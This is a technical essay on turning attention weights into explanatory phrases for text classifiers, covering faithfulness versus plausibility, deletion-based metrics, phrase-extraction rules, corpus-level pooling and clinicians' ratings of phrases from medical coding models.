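# Extracting phrases from attention weights to explain text classifiers, and how far the phrases can be trusted

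## What attention weights are and what it means for a phrase to explain a prediction

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of several classes. It might label a film review as positive or negative, or a hospital discharge summary as diabetes or no diabetes. It outputs a label and a probability, but people often also want to know which words led to the label. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give some of the usual reasons in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A clinician wants to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer investigating an error wants to find the spurious cue behind it. Lenders in the United States must answer the same question about their credit models by law, because a creditor that turns down a loan must state its principal reasons, and these must match the factors it actually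 scored.

Attention, a component of many neural classifiers, gives every piece of the text a weight. These weights seem to explain a prediction with no extra work, and they are easy to display by shading the heavily weighted words. Some researchers also extract a short run of these words and present it as the phrase behind the prediction. It is surprisingly hard to tell whether the classifier used that phrase or whether readers merely find it convincing.

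### From tokens to a prediction

Before a neural network can process a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of numbers called an embedding. In most of the early work on attention as explanation, the classifier then ran these embeddings through a recurrent network, which processes the text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The usual choice was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), which combines one network that works from left to right with another that works from right to left. For a text of $T$ tokens, this produces one vector per token, and these vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$ are called hidden states.

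Attention boils these $T$ vectors down to one. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the standard recipe. A small function gives each hidden state a score,

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q),$$

where training sets the values of $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The vector $q$ is a query. In question answering it encodes the question; in plain classification there is no question, and $q$ is just one more set of trained numbers. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, the network takes the weighted average of the hidden states, and an output layer converts that average into a probability:

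$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

If the words in "not a good film" have scores of 2, 0, 2 and 1, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 18.5, gives attention weights of 0.40, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15. The weights in the run "not a good" add up to a cumulative attention of 0.85.

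What does a weight of 0.40 mean? Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give a neat answer. Before the final squashing into a probability, the output layer is linear, and because the weights sum to 1 one can push it inside the sum:

$$w^\top \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(w^\top h_t + b).$$

Each bracket on the right is the score that the classifier would give if position $t$ had all the attention. The prediction is the average of these scores, weighted by attention. A position with a large weight but a score near zero pushes the prediction towards neither class, so the weight alone does not measure how much a position contributes.

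Transformers, the design behind most current language models, do this on a much larger scale. Every position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV,$$

with $d$ the length of a query vector. $A$ is a square table. Its row $i$ holds weights that sum to 1 and fix how much every position counts towards the new vector at position $i$. Each layer runs several of these computations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own table. BERT-Base, a widely studied transformer from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads and therefore 144 tables for a single text, where the recurrent classifier has one row of weights. Which of them to read is a problem in its own right.

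### Why phrases, and what the weight sits on

The main reason to extract phrases is that single words lose negation, idiom and most grammatical structure. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "not good" as negative and puts its largest attention weight on "good". A reader who sees only "good" highlighted will conclude that something has gone badly wrong, but highlighting the whole phrase makes the prediction understandable.

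Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that any display of word-by-word importance assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. "Not good" breaks this assumption because "not" changes what "good" contributes. Presenting the two words as one phrase fixes the display, but if the rule that picked the phrase only added up separate word weights, the selection still depends on the same assumption.

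A second complication, which matters more for everything built on attention, is that the weight on "good" applies to the hidden state at that position, not to the word alone. A bidirectional LSTM computes that state from the entire text, so it may already include information from "not", or from half the review.

Tutek and Šnajder measured the extent of this problem by feeding hidden states to the output layer one at a time. In an example sentence from a standard set of film reviews, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave almost the same probability as the full text. On AG News, where the classifier had to distinguish world news from business news, a single position gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89 in correctly classified texts, compared with 0.5 for chance. If nearly every hidden state is enough to produce the prediction, the distribution of attention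 hardly matters, and a phrase extracted where attention is highest need not contain the evidence.

One remedy Tutek and Šnajder tried adds a penalty during training that pulls each hidden state towards the embedding of its own word. The single-position average on AG News then fell to 0.62, as would be expected if neutral words had become neutral again, while the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. They say this makes attention a better explanation, but not a foolproof one.

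Jain and Wallace's evidence points to the same cause, the LSTM's mixing of information between words. They compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each input token, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. On hospital notes about anaemia, the correlation was about 0.42 with a bidirectional LSTM. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, it rose to 0.81, and on film reviews it rose from about 0.4 to 0.69. Gradients are not a gold standard, as Jain and Wallace themselves say, and researchers have argued ever since about whether attention explains anything. But both set-ups used the same attention mechanism and differed in whether the layer before it mixed information between words.

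A classifier can avoid the mixing by applying its first layer of attention directly to word embeddings that are fixed for each word, so that each weight belongs to one word. Liu, Greene and Dong (2022) built a news classifier this way in *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, and it reached 79.8% accuracy on a set of articles in 15 categories. With context-dependent embeddings from a transformer, the same design reached 82.8%, but they concede that this version is harder to interpret. Most developers will not give up three points of accuracy to make the weights easier to interpret.

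Transformers mix tokens even more heavily. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each hidden vector in BERT comes from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original one in 30% of cases. A simple linear map could still recover the original token from the final layer 93% of the time.

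Brunner and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours contributed the most in every layer, although the contribution of distant words grew in later layers. If the state at "good" is mostly a blend of "good" and the words beside it, a run of a few tokens is a better guess at what the weight refers to than a single token is, but it is still a guess.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define two terms needed to evaluate such phrases. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. An explanation can have either one without the other. To show why this matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A persuasive explanation that is wrong about the model leaves the judge worse off than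 one that looks like nonsense, because the judge would at least be suspicious of the nonsense.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking at a phrase whether the model used it, and if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the phrase. So when doctors approve of an extracted phrase, or when it matches one that an annotator marked, that is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights did not reflect how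 the model made its predictions.

Even people who know the difference between faithfulness and plausibility can confuse them. Tutek and Šnajder, for instance, describe a faithful attention distribution as one that puts most of its mass on words a human reader would judge relevant to the task, which is a definition of plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is shorter than the computation it explains, so it leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input on which it misleads. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input.

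### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To put a number on faithfulness, most researchers delete words and look at what happens to the prediction. The standard formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on text $x$, and $r$ for the extracted phrase. Then

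$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j,$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the phrase. Comprehensiveness should be high: take the phrase away and the probability ought to fall. Sufficiency, confusingly, should be low, because it records what the model loses when the phrase is all it has. Either can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident once its supposed reason was gone.

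Here are some invented figures for "the film is not good", which a classifier calls negative with probability 0.92.

| Phrase | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| "good" | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The two-word phrase wins on both counts, and "good" on its own points the classifier to the opposite label.

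Longer phrases tend to score higher on comprehensiveness because deleting more text usually changes the prediction more. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues rank tokens by score, delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and average the results. They report the same figure for randomly ranked tokens as a baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) controls for length more directly, by deleting equal numbers of tokens when comparing phrases with single words.

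The ERASER results show that attention weights can score well on plausibility but poorly on faithfulness. One task used full-length reports of medical trials in which doctors had marked the evidence passages. Attention weights matched those passages far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014). Yet their comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than that of randomly chosen words. The classifier was poor (F1 of 0.43), so I would not rely much on this case alone.

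The film-review results rest on a much better classifier, with an F1 score of 0.97.

Attention again agreed best with the human marks, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random deletion. The two methods scored almost the same on sufficiency, so how faithful attention looks depends on which formula one uses.

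Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about the same phrase. Suppose a review contains the word "dreadful" twice. Either occurrence alone may be enough for a negative label, so it scores well on sufficiency, but deleting it changes little because the other remains, so it scores badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. On their account, neither measure is faulty. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the phrase, while sufficiency tests whether the phrase alone is enough to produce it. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) uses the second criterion, defining a rationale as a short excerpt on which the model makes the same prediction as on the full text. Readers can't tell which claim an extracted phrase makes unless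 whoever presents it says so.

### Texts with holes in them

Both measures are hard to interpret because they test the model on text unlike its training data. Deleting "not good" from the example leaves only "the film is". If the probability falls, the model may have lost the evidence it relied on, or it may just be reacting unpredictably to a broken sentence. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes deleting the same inputs from the training data, retraining, and then measuring how much performance falls. This removes the ambiguity, but it requires considerable computation and tests a new model rather than the original one.

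*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. A word is "removed" by replacing it with a blank placeholder, so every test compares the classifier's output on the real word with its output on a placeholder it never saw in training. The output on the placeholder depends on the random numbers the classifier started from and on other accidents of training, and so the importance score depends on them too.

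The effect is large in ordinary classifiers too. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen tokens from film-review sentences in different ways. Replacing their embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the placeholder did. They then trained classifiers on both whole texts and texts with tokens removed, so that the classifiers would be used to gaps. Accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but comprehensiveness scores fell by as much as 24 points out of 100 for explanations found by the same search method. A good part of the original scores had therefore come from the classifiers' unfamiliarity with gaps.

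*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler alternative to deleting whole tokens, which is to mask part of each token's embedding in proportion to its importance. Deletion is still common, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses it to score explanations of large language models by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For a classifier with ordinary training, a comprehensiveness of 0.37 is hard to interpret by itself. It is easier to interpret when compared with the figure for a random phrase of the same length, because both texts are then missing the same number of tokens, though the classifier may not handle the two deletions in the same way.

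## How a row of attention weights is turned into phrases

A classifier with attention produces one weight per token and no phrases, so anyone who wants phrases has to choose a rule for extracting them. Different rules can give very different phrases from the same weights. Take "The plot was not at all convincing to me", from an invented film review. A classifier labels it negative and distributes its attention like this:

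| The | plot | was | not | at | all | convincing | to | me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

### Merging word pieces

A transformer's tokenizer may split "convincing" into "convinc" and "ing", and a program then has to merge the pieces before it can show a phrase. If their weights are 0.25 and 0.15, adding them gives the 0.40 in the table. Averaging them gives 0.20, which is less than the weight of "not", so the choice changes which word ranks highest.

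*Rule-Enhanced Active Learning for Semi-Automated Weak Supervision* (Kartchner, Nakajima An and colleagues, 2022) describes REGAL, a system that searches unlabelled texts for words and phrases that could serve as labelling rules. REGAL adds up the attention weights of a word's pieces. An earlier version, described in *ReGAL* by Kartchner, Ren and colleagues, did not merge the pieces. It proposed "he", a fragment of some longer word, as a cue for positive restaurant reviews, and the students who checked the proposals rejected that cue.

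Adding the weights of a word's pieces favors words with many pieces. A drug name that splits into five pieces would stand out even if the classifier spread its attention evenly, because its total includes five weights. Tokenizers also add markers at the start and end of a text. If a program drops these markers, the remaining weights no longer sum to 1, so the program should rescale them before applying any threshold.

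### Thresholds on single words

The simplest rule keeps every word whose weight reaches a threshold and joins adjacent kept words into phrases. With a threshold of 0.10, the example gives "plot", "not", "convincing" and "me". No two of these are adjacent, so the reader gets four separate words. A program could fill one-word gaps, but here that would produce "plot was not" and "convincing to me", which is worse.

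Thresholds on single words are still common. *WellXplain* (2023), which classifies Reddit posts by aspects of wellbeing, sets its threshold by experiment and compares the words above it with passages that people marked. *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* describes highlighting the words above a threshold to train new hospital coders. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (2019) applies tanh to each weight before applying the threshold. Since tanh preserves the order of the weights, this amounts to using a different threshold.

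A fixed threshold is stricter for longer texts. Because the weights sum to 1, the average weight among $n$ words is $1/n$, or 0.11 in the example and 0.002 in a text of 500 words. A threshold of 0.10 is therefore slightly below the average in the example and 50 times the average in the longer text. *AdapLeR* (2022) uses $1/n$ as the cut-off when it compares attention with human rationales. In the example, this cut-off leaves "not" and "convincing".

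Some researchers change the classifier instead. *The Explanation Game* (2020) replaces softmax with functions that can give a word a weight of exactly zero, and counts every word with a non-zero weight as part of the explanation. The trained classifier then determines the number of words, so nobody has to pick a cut-off. This number is not always sensible, however. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (2023) shows examples from long texts in which one form of attention scored most tokens close to 1, while two others selected no tokens.

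### Fixed windows and ready-made phrases

A program can get a readable phrase every time by fixing the phrase length and taking the run of that many words with the largest total weight. A length of three gives "convincing to me" (0.53), and a length of four gives "not at all convincing" (0.72).

*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) used four-word phrases, a length that a human reader might plausibly pick out. For its attention model, it took the phrase at the position with the largest weight. For the logistic regression it compared it with, it used the summing rule, adding the coefficients of the words in each window. The physician who judged the phrases also saw five words on either side. This is an easy precaution against misreading, since a reader who saw "convincing to me" with that much context would also see "not".

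Another option is to split the text into phrases with a parser and then add up the attention inside each one. The results are always grammatical, but the parser's phrases limit what can count as evidence. The example contains only two noun phrases, "The plot" (0.12) and "me" (0.10), so a rule that sums attention over noun phrases would return "The plot" and could never return "not" or "convincing".

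In *Understood in Translation*, Christofidellis, Manica and colleagues (2020) used noun phrases to find entities, such as genes and diseases, in sentences about Covid-19, a task that suits noun phrases better. To score a phrase, they double each word's weight, add the weights of its neighbours in the parse, double the result again unless the word is a stop word (a very common word such as "the"), and sum over the phrase. On the film review, "The plot" would get 0.64 and "me" 0.23, but these scores are no longer shares of attention. The method found the right entities 82% of the time, but on only 24 texts, and they picked the attention head that worked best. They present it as a proof of concept. *Attention-Seeker* (2024) also scores ready-made candidate phrases, using self-attention in Llama 3 to find a document's key phrases.

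### The shortest run that reaches a threshold

A fixed window gives every phrase the same length, whether attention is concentrated on one word or spread over ten. The cumulative rule instead sets a minimum share of attention, $\tau$, and selects the shortest run of words whose weights add up to at least $\tau$. If several runs are equally short, it selects the one with the largest total weight.

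An efficient program starts by computing running totals, or prefix sums. Let $S_0 = 0$ and $S_j = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_j$. The cumulative attention of the run from word $i$ to word $j$ is then a single subtraction, $S_j - S_{i-1}$. The program moves two pointers through the text, one for the start of the run and one for its end:

1. Place both pointers on the first word.
2. While the run would still reach $\tau$ without its first word, that is, while $S_j - S_i \ge \tau$, move the start pointer $i$ one word to the right.
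3. If the run reaches $\tau$, compare it with the best run so far. Keep it if it is shorter, or equally short and heavier.
4. Move the end pointer $j$ one word to the right and go back to step 2, until the text runs out.

With $\tau = 0.6$, the search goes as follows.

| End of run | Running total | Shortest run ending here that reaches 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | none |
| plot | 0.12 | none |
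| was | 0.15 | none |
| not | 0.37 | none |
| at | 0.41 | none |
| all | 0.47 | none |
| convincing | 0.87 | "not at all convincing" (0.72) |
| to | 0.90 | "not at all convincing to" (0.75) |
| me | 1.00 | "at all convincing to me" (0.63) |

The method selects the four-word run. One pass through the text is enough because attention weights are never negative. Adding a word on the right therefore cannot lower a run's total, so the start pointer never needs to return to a word it has passed. Each pointer crosses the text at most once, so a 500-word text takes fewer than 1,000 pointer moves, even though it contains 125,250 possible runs.

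This shortcut can fail when scores can be negative, as many gradient-based scores can. Suppose three words score 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.5. The last word alone meets the threshold, but the program returns all three words. The start pointer stays on the first word because dropping that word would lower the total from 0.6 to 0.3, which is below the threshold.

The cumulative rule is best described as one of a family of practices, since no single paper seems to have introduced it. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) ranks words by attention and adds up the weights ranked above the most influential word, to measure how much misplaced attention a reader would go through before finding it. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) picks non-overlapping phrases by the summed effects of their words, using gradient-based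 scores. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* charts the 30 phrases in a patient's record that received the highest cumulative attention from a large language model's output token. *READ* (2026) reports the smallest fraction of a video clip that holds half of the total attribution.

*READ* also measures contiguity, the extent to which the selected parts touch one another. Its control, a fixed patch in the centre of the picture, gets a perfect score although it has nothing to do with the video or the model. Similarly, the cumulative rule for text always returns an unbroken run of words, so the contiguity of a phrase is no evidence that the classifier treated it as a unit.

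### Small changes of threshold

The cumulative rule gives these results as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Extracted phrase | Cumulative attention |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.40 | "convincing" | 0.40 |
| 0.41 to 0.46 | "all convincing" | 0.46 |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | "convincing to me" | 0.53 |
| 0.54 to 0.72 | "not at all convincing" | 0.72 |
| 0.73 to 0.75 | "was not at all convincing" or "not at all convincing to" | 0.75 |
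| 0.76 to 0.85 | "plot was not at all convincing" or "not at all convincing to me" | 0.85 |

The phrase given as the reason for the negative label reads as praise at a threshold of 0.5 and as a complaint at 0.6. The change happens between 0.53 and 0.54, although the classifier, its weights and its prediction stay the same. Someone judging plausibility would probably reject the first phrase and approve the second, but would learn nothing about the classifier from the difference.

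The extracted phrase also depends on how the program breaks ties. "At all convincing" reaches exactly 0.50, so a program that kept the first of the shortest runs, rather than the heaviest, would return it at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8, two six-word runs tie at 0.85, one about the plot and the other about the reviewer. The program's tie-breaking rule determines which one the reader sees, and papers are unlikely to mention that rule.

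Showing the phrase at several thresholds would give readers more information than any one row of the table. Here "convincing" appears in every phrase, and "not" appears in every phrase from 0.54 upwards.

### What even attention would give

If a classifier spread its attention evenly, $L$ words out of $n$ would hold a share of $L/n$. For four words out of nine, this chance level is 0.44, so the 0.72 on "not at all convincing" is only 1.6 times chance. In a text of 500 words, the chance level for four words is 0.008, so a share of 0.72 would be 90 times chance.

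This makes it hard to use one threshold for short and long texts. With even attention, a threshold of 0.5 selects five words out of nine but 250 out of 500. Uneven attention does not necessarily solve the problem. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) proves that if the raw scores are independent and keep the same distribution as a text grows, the number of top-scoring tokens needed to hold a fixed share of attention grows in proportion to the text's length. An unbroken run needs at least that many tokens, so a threshold that selects a four-word phrase in a sentence may select several paragraphs in a hospital report. The proof does not cover cases where attention becomes sharper in longer texts or a few positions keep a large share of it however long the text gets, and either may happen in real classifiers.

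Even $L/n$ understates the cumulative attention a run can reach by chance, because the rule picks the best of all the runs. In 41% of the possible orderings of the example's nine weights, some run of four words has a cumulative attention of at least 0.72. The two heaviest weights only have to land close together, which happens easily in a short sentence. Shuffling a text's weights and running the same rule again therefore gives a better baseline than $L/n$, and it takes very little compute.

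Dividing a phrase's total by its length overcorrects in favour of single words. An average can never exceed the largest number in it, so no phrase can score higher than its heaviest word alone. For example, "convincing" averages 0.40 and "not at all convincing" averages 0.18. Dividing by the chance level has the same effect, since the result is the average multiplied by $n$, so "convincing" has 3.6 times its chance level. Averages can rank runs of the same length, where they agree with sums, or runs above some minimum length, but then somebody has to choose the minimum.

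### Letting the scores set the length

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, use the scores to determine how many words to show. Their rule keeps a word if it scores higher than both of its neighbours and higher than the average for the text. They tested it with six attribution methods, based on gradients or on altered inputs, on pairs of short sentences in which annotators had highlighted four words on average. The rule kept between 4.5 and 7.3 words on average, depending on the method.

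Kamp and colleagues did not test their rule on attention weights. The average attention weight is always $1/n$, so the rule's second condition would be the same as the cut-off from *AdapLeR*. In the film review, the rule would drop "plot", a local peak just below 0.11, and keep "not" and "convincing" without the words between them. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their rule finds isolated words, whereas people tend to group words into phrases.

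The results still depend on the cut-off. When Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, raised it from the mean to one standard deviation above the mean, the average number of selected words fell to between 2.2 and 2.7. They also tested whether each method agreed more with other methods than with a shuffled copy of its own scores, as it should with a good cut-off. Two of the six methods failed when the cut-off was the mean of all scores, but all six passed when it was the mean of the positive scores only. Using only positive scores would make no difference to softmax attention, where every weight is positive.

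Kamp and colleagues used a parser to group words into phrases and counted a whole phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected word. Average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale that starts at 0.5. One reason is that some methods tend to pick "the" where others pick the noun after it. The real gain is probably smaller than it looks, because random selections also agreed slightly more on phrases (0.57) than on words (0.54), and those baselines assumed only four selected words per text, fewer than the dynamic rule usually picks. A parser may also separate a negation from the word it negates. It would probably split the film review into "was not", "at all" and "convincing".

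In *SpanPredict*, Subramanian, Engelhard and colleagues train the classifier to locate phrases itself, so they don't have to choose a phrase length afterwards. The classifier's prediction is a sum of contributions from those phrases.

### Pooling phrases over a corpus

A phrase from one text is weak evidence of what a classifier has learned about a whole class, so researchers add up attention weights over thousands of texts and list the highest-scoring words or phrases for each class.

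In REGAL's code, a function in *phrase_rules.py* joins the words of a batch of documents into one sequence and scores every $k$-word window by its total attention. It calculates each score by taking the running total of attention at the end of the window and subtracting the total from $k$ places earlier. It discards windows that cross a document boundary. It then adds up the scores of identical phrases separately for each class, and can ignore any phrase that is not on a ready-made list.

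Plain totals favour common words, which collect a little attention in text after text. Kartchner and colleagues correct for this by scoring phrase $v$ for class $c$ as

$$\tau_v^{(c)} = \frac{1}{N_v^{\gamma}} \sum_{i} \sum_{t:\, v_{i,t}=v} p_i^{(c)}\, a_{i,t}^{(c)},$$

where $N_v$ is the number of times the phrase occurs, $p_i^{(c)}$ is the predicted probability that document $i$ belongs to the class, and $a_{i,t}^{(c)}$ is the attention on the phrase's occurrence at position $t$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the plain total, and $\gamma = 1$ gives an average per occurrence, which favours rare phrases. They recommend values between 0.5 and 0.9.

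The choice of $\gamma$ within that range can change which phrase ranks higher. Suppose "bad" occurs 10,000 times in negative reviews with an average weight of 0.05, "laughable" occurs 50 times with an average weight of 0.40, and the classifier is certain of every label. With $\gamma = 0.5$, "bad" scores 5.0 and "laughable" 2.8, but with $\gamma = 0.7$ they score 0.8 and 1.3. REGAL also discards phrases that occur too rarely and those whose score for the best class is barely above the score for the second best.

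*Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) adds up a word's attention over all the texts that received a given label, then divides the total by the word's frequency in the whole training corpus plus a constant, set at 1,000. Dividing by frequency lowers the scores of stop words and punctuation, and the constant lowers the scores of rare words. For example, a word that occurs only ten times cannot score above 0.01, even if it receives all the attention every time.

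Neither correction accounts for classes of unequal size. Suppose there are 9,000 positive reviews and 1,000 negative ones, and "film" appears once in every review, with an average weight of 0.02 in both classes. Its weights add up to 180 in the positive reviews and 20 in the negative ones, so it looks like a strong sign of a positive review. The ratio stays at nine to one after dividing both totals by the word's overall frequency, but dividing each total by the number of reviews in its class gives 0.02 for both, which correctly shows that the word favors neither class. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling equal numbers of texts from each class.

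A list of cues can favor one class even when the classes are balanced. The rules that REGAL found for film reviews were right 79% of the time on average, but when Kartchner and colleagues combined them, the resulting labels were right only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The rules voted for one class 3.6 times as often as for the other. Balancing the votes raised accuracy by 6.6 points, so the imbalance explains only part of the failure. On most of their other datasets, balancing made little difference or slightly worsened the results.

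Pooling single words also loses negation, just as it does in a single text. In its second round, the early version of REGAL proposed "positive", "fine" and "decent" as signs of a negative restaurant review, and the students rejected all three. Kartchner and colleagues do not say where the words came from, but phrases such as "nothing positive" would produce this result. Longer phrases keep the negation but split the evidence, because "not convincing", "not at all convincing" and "hardly convincing" all get separate totals.

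The lists are most useful when they contain something odd. Shi and colleagues found "boston", "massachusetts" and "cambridge" among the top 20 words for business news, and traced them to the many business articles from *The Boston Globe*. A heatmap of one article might show "boston" shaded without making anyone suspicious. The numbers 7, 8 and 9 ranked high for positive film reviews because reviewers often state their rating. In REGAL's lists, "server" and "scalable" indicated architects, presumably software architects, and place names such as "alaska" and "norfolk" indicated physicians.

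To check that such words matter to the predictions, Shi and colleagues fed the five most attended words of each text into a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that combines evidence from separate words. This classifier used the scores from the lists and agreed with the original classifier on about 85% of texts. The original classifier was wrong 16 to 22% of the time when the two disagreed, compared with about 5% when they agreed, so disagreement is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong.

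The 85% is weaker evidence that the lists explain the original classifier's predictions. It shows that the listed words carry enough information to predict the label, but another model could use "boston" even if the original classifier ignored it. A more direct test would be to replace "boston" with another city's name and run the original classifier again.

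## Phrases extracted from clinical notes and judged by clinicians

After a patient leaves hospital, human coders translate the notes into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and other purposes. The coders record the codes but not the passages that led to them. If a classifier supplied the passage with each code, a reviewer would not have to search the whole note, and a doctor could judge whether the passage supported the code.

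### A separate row of attention for every code

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), James Mullenbach and colleagues described a classifier for this task called CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification). They trained it on 47,724 discharge summaries from intensive care, which averaged about 1,500 words and 16 codes each, out of about 8,900 possible codes. CAML computes a separate row of attention weights for every code, a design known as label-specific attention. A single row would explain little, because a passage that supports a code for heart failure does not support a code for an aneurysm.

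CAML first slides a filter along the note and turns each window of neighbouring words into a vector $h_n$. An automatic search over settings chose a window of ten words, the widest it could choose. Each code $\ell$ has two trained vectors of its own, $u_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$, and a trained constant $b_\ell$. With the window vectors side by side in a matrix $H$, the calculation is

$$\alpha_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(H^\top u_\ell), \qquad v_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n} h_n, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^\top v_\ell + b_\ell).$$

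The vector $u_\ell$ controls where the code's attention goes, and $\beta_\ell$ controls whether the text there counts for or against the code. The phrase comes from the position with the largest attention weight, so the choice depends on $u_\ell$ but not on $\beta_\ell$. Suppose one window gets 0.30 of a code's attention and scores −0.5 on $\beta_\ell^\top h_n + b_\ell$, while another gets 0.20 and scores 6. The reader is shown the first window, even though it lowers the code's total by 0.15 and the second raises it by 1.2.

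Each of CAML's vectors depends on only ten words, so a heavily weighted vector cannot contain information from a sentence elsewhere in the note, as it can in a recurrent classifier. The reader sees four words with five more on each side, which covers nearly all of the ten-word window.

Later coding models kept the label-specific attention but lost this advantage. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compares CAML with two of them. LAAT replaces the filter with a bidirectional LSTM, and PLM-ICD with a transformer trained on medical text. In both, the vector at one position can contain information from distant parts of the text. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022) describes further variants, including one that divides the text into segments and computes label-specific features for each.

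### The physician's ratings

Mullenbach and colleagues asked one physician to judge phrases for 100 predicted codes. For each code, he saw the official description and four phrases, each from a different method, but was not told which method produced which phrase. He selected every phrase that he felt adequately explained the code, and could mark some as "highly informative".

| Method | Phrase it picks | Informative | Highly informative |
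|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | the one with the largest attention weight | 46 | 22 |
| Code descriptions | the one closest in wording to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | the one whose words have the largest total coefficient | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | the one where the filters that matter most for the code respond most strongly | 36 | 13 |

It is unclear whether the first column of ratings includes the second. The physician rejected 54 of CAML's 100 phrases if it does, and 32 if it does not. No phrase can properly explain a wrong code, and some of the codes these phrases were meant to explain were presumably wrong, since on average only 71% of CAML's eight most confident codes per note were correct.

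The differences at the top of the table are too small to rank the methods. With 100 codes, a count of 22 is consistent with a true rate of about 15% to 31%, and a second physician might have chosen differently.

The description method uses no classifier. It chooses a phrase by comparing the words of the note with those of the code's description, so it would return the same phrase even if CAML had ignored that passage. Yet the physician liked its phrases about as much as CAML's. His approval therefore shows that a phrase is plausible, but it cannot show that CAML relied on it.

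The comparison somewhat favoured the description method, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases where no phrase in the note resembled the description, about 12% of the pairs of notes and codes in the test set. Counting those as failures would lower the method's 48 to about 42, which is still close to CAML's 46. The method's success is not very surprising, since the physician had the description in front of him. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, also found that the evidence human coders mark matches the code descriptions to some extent.

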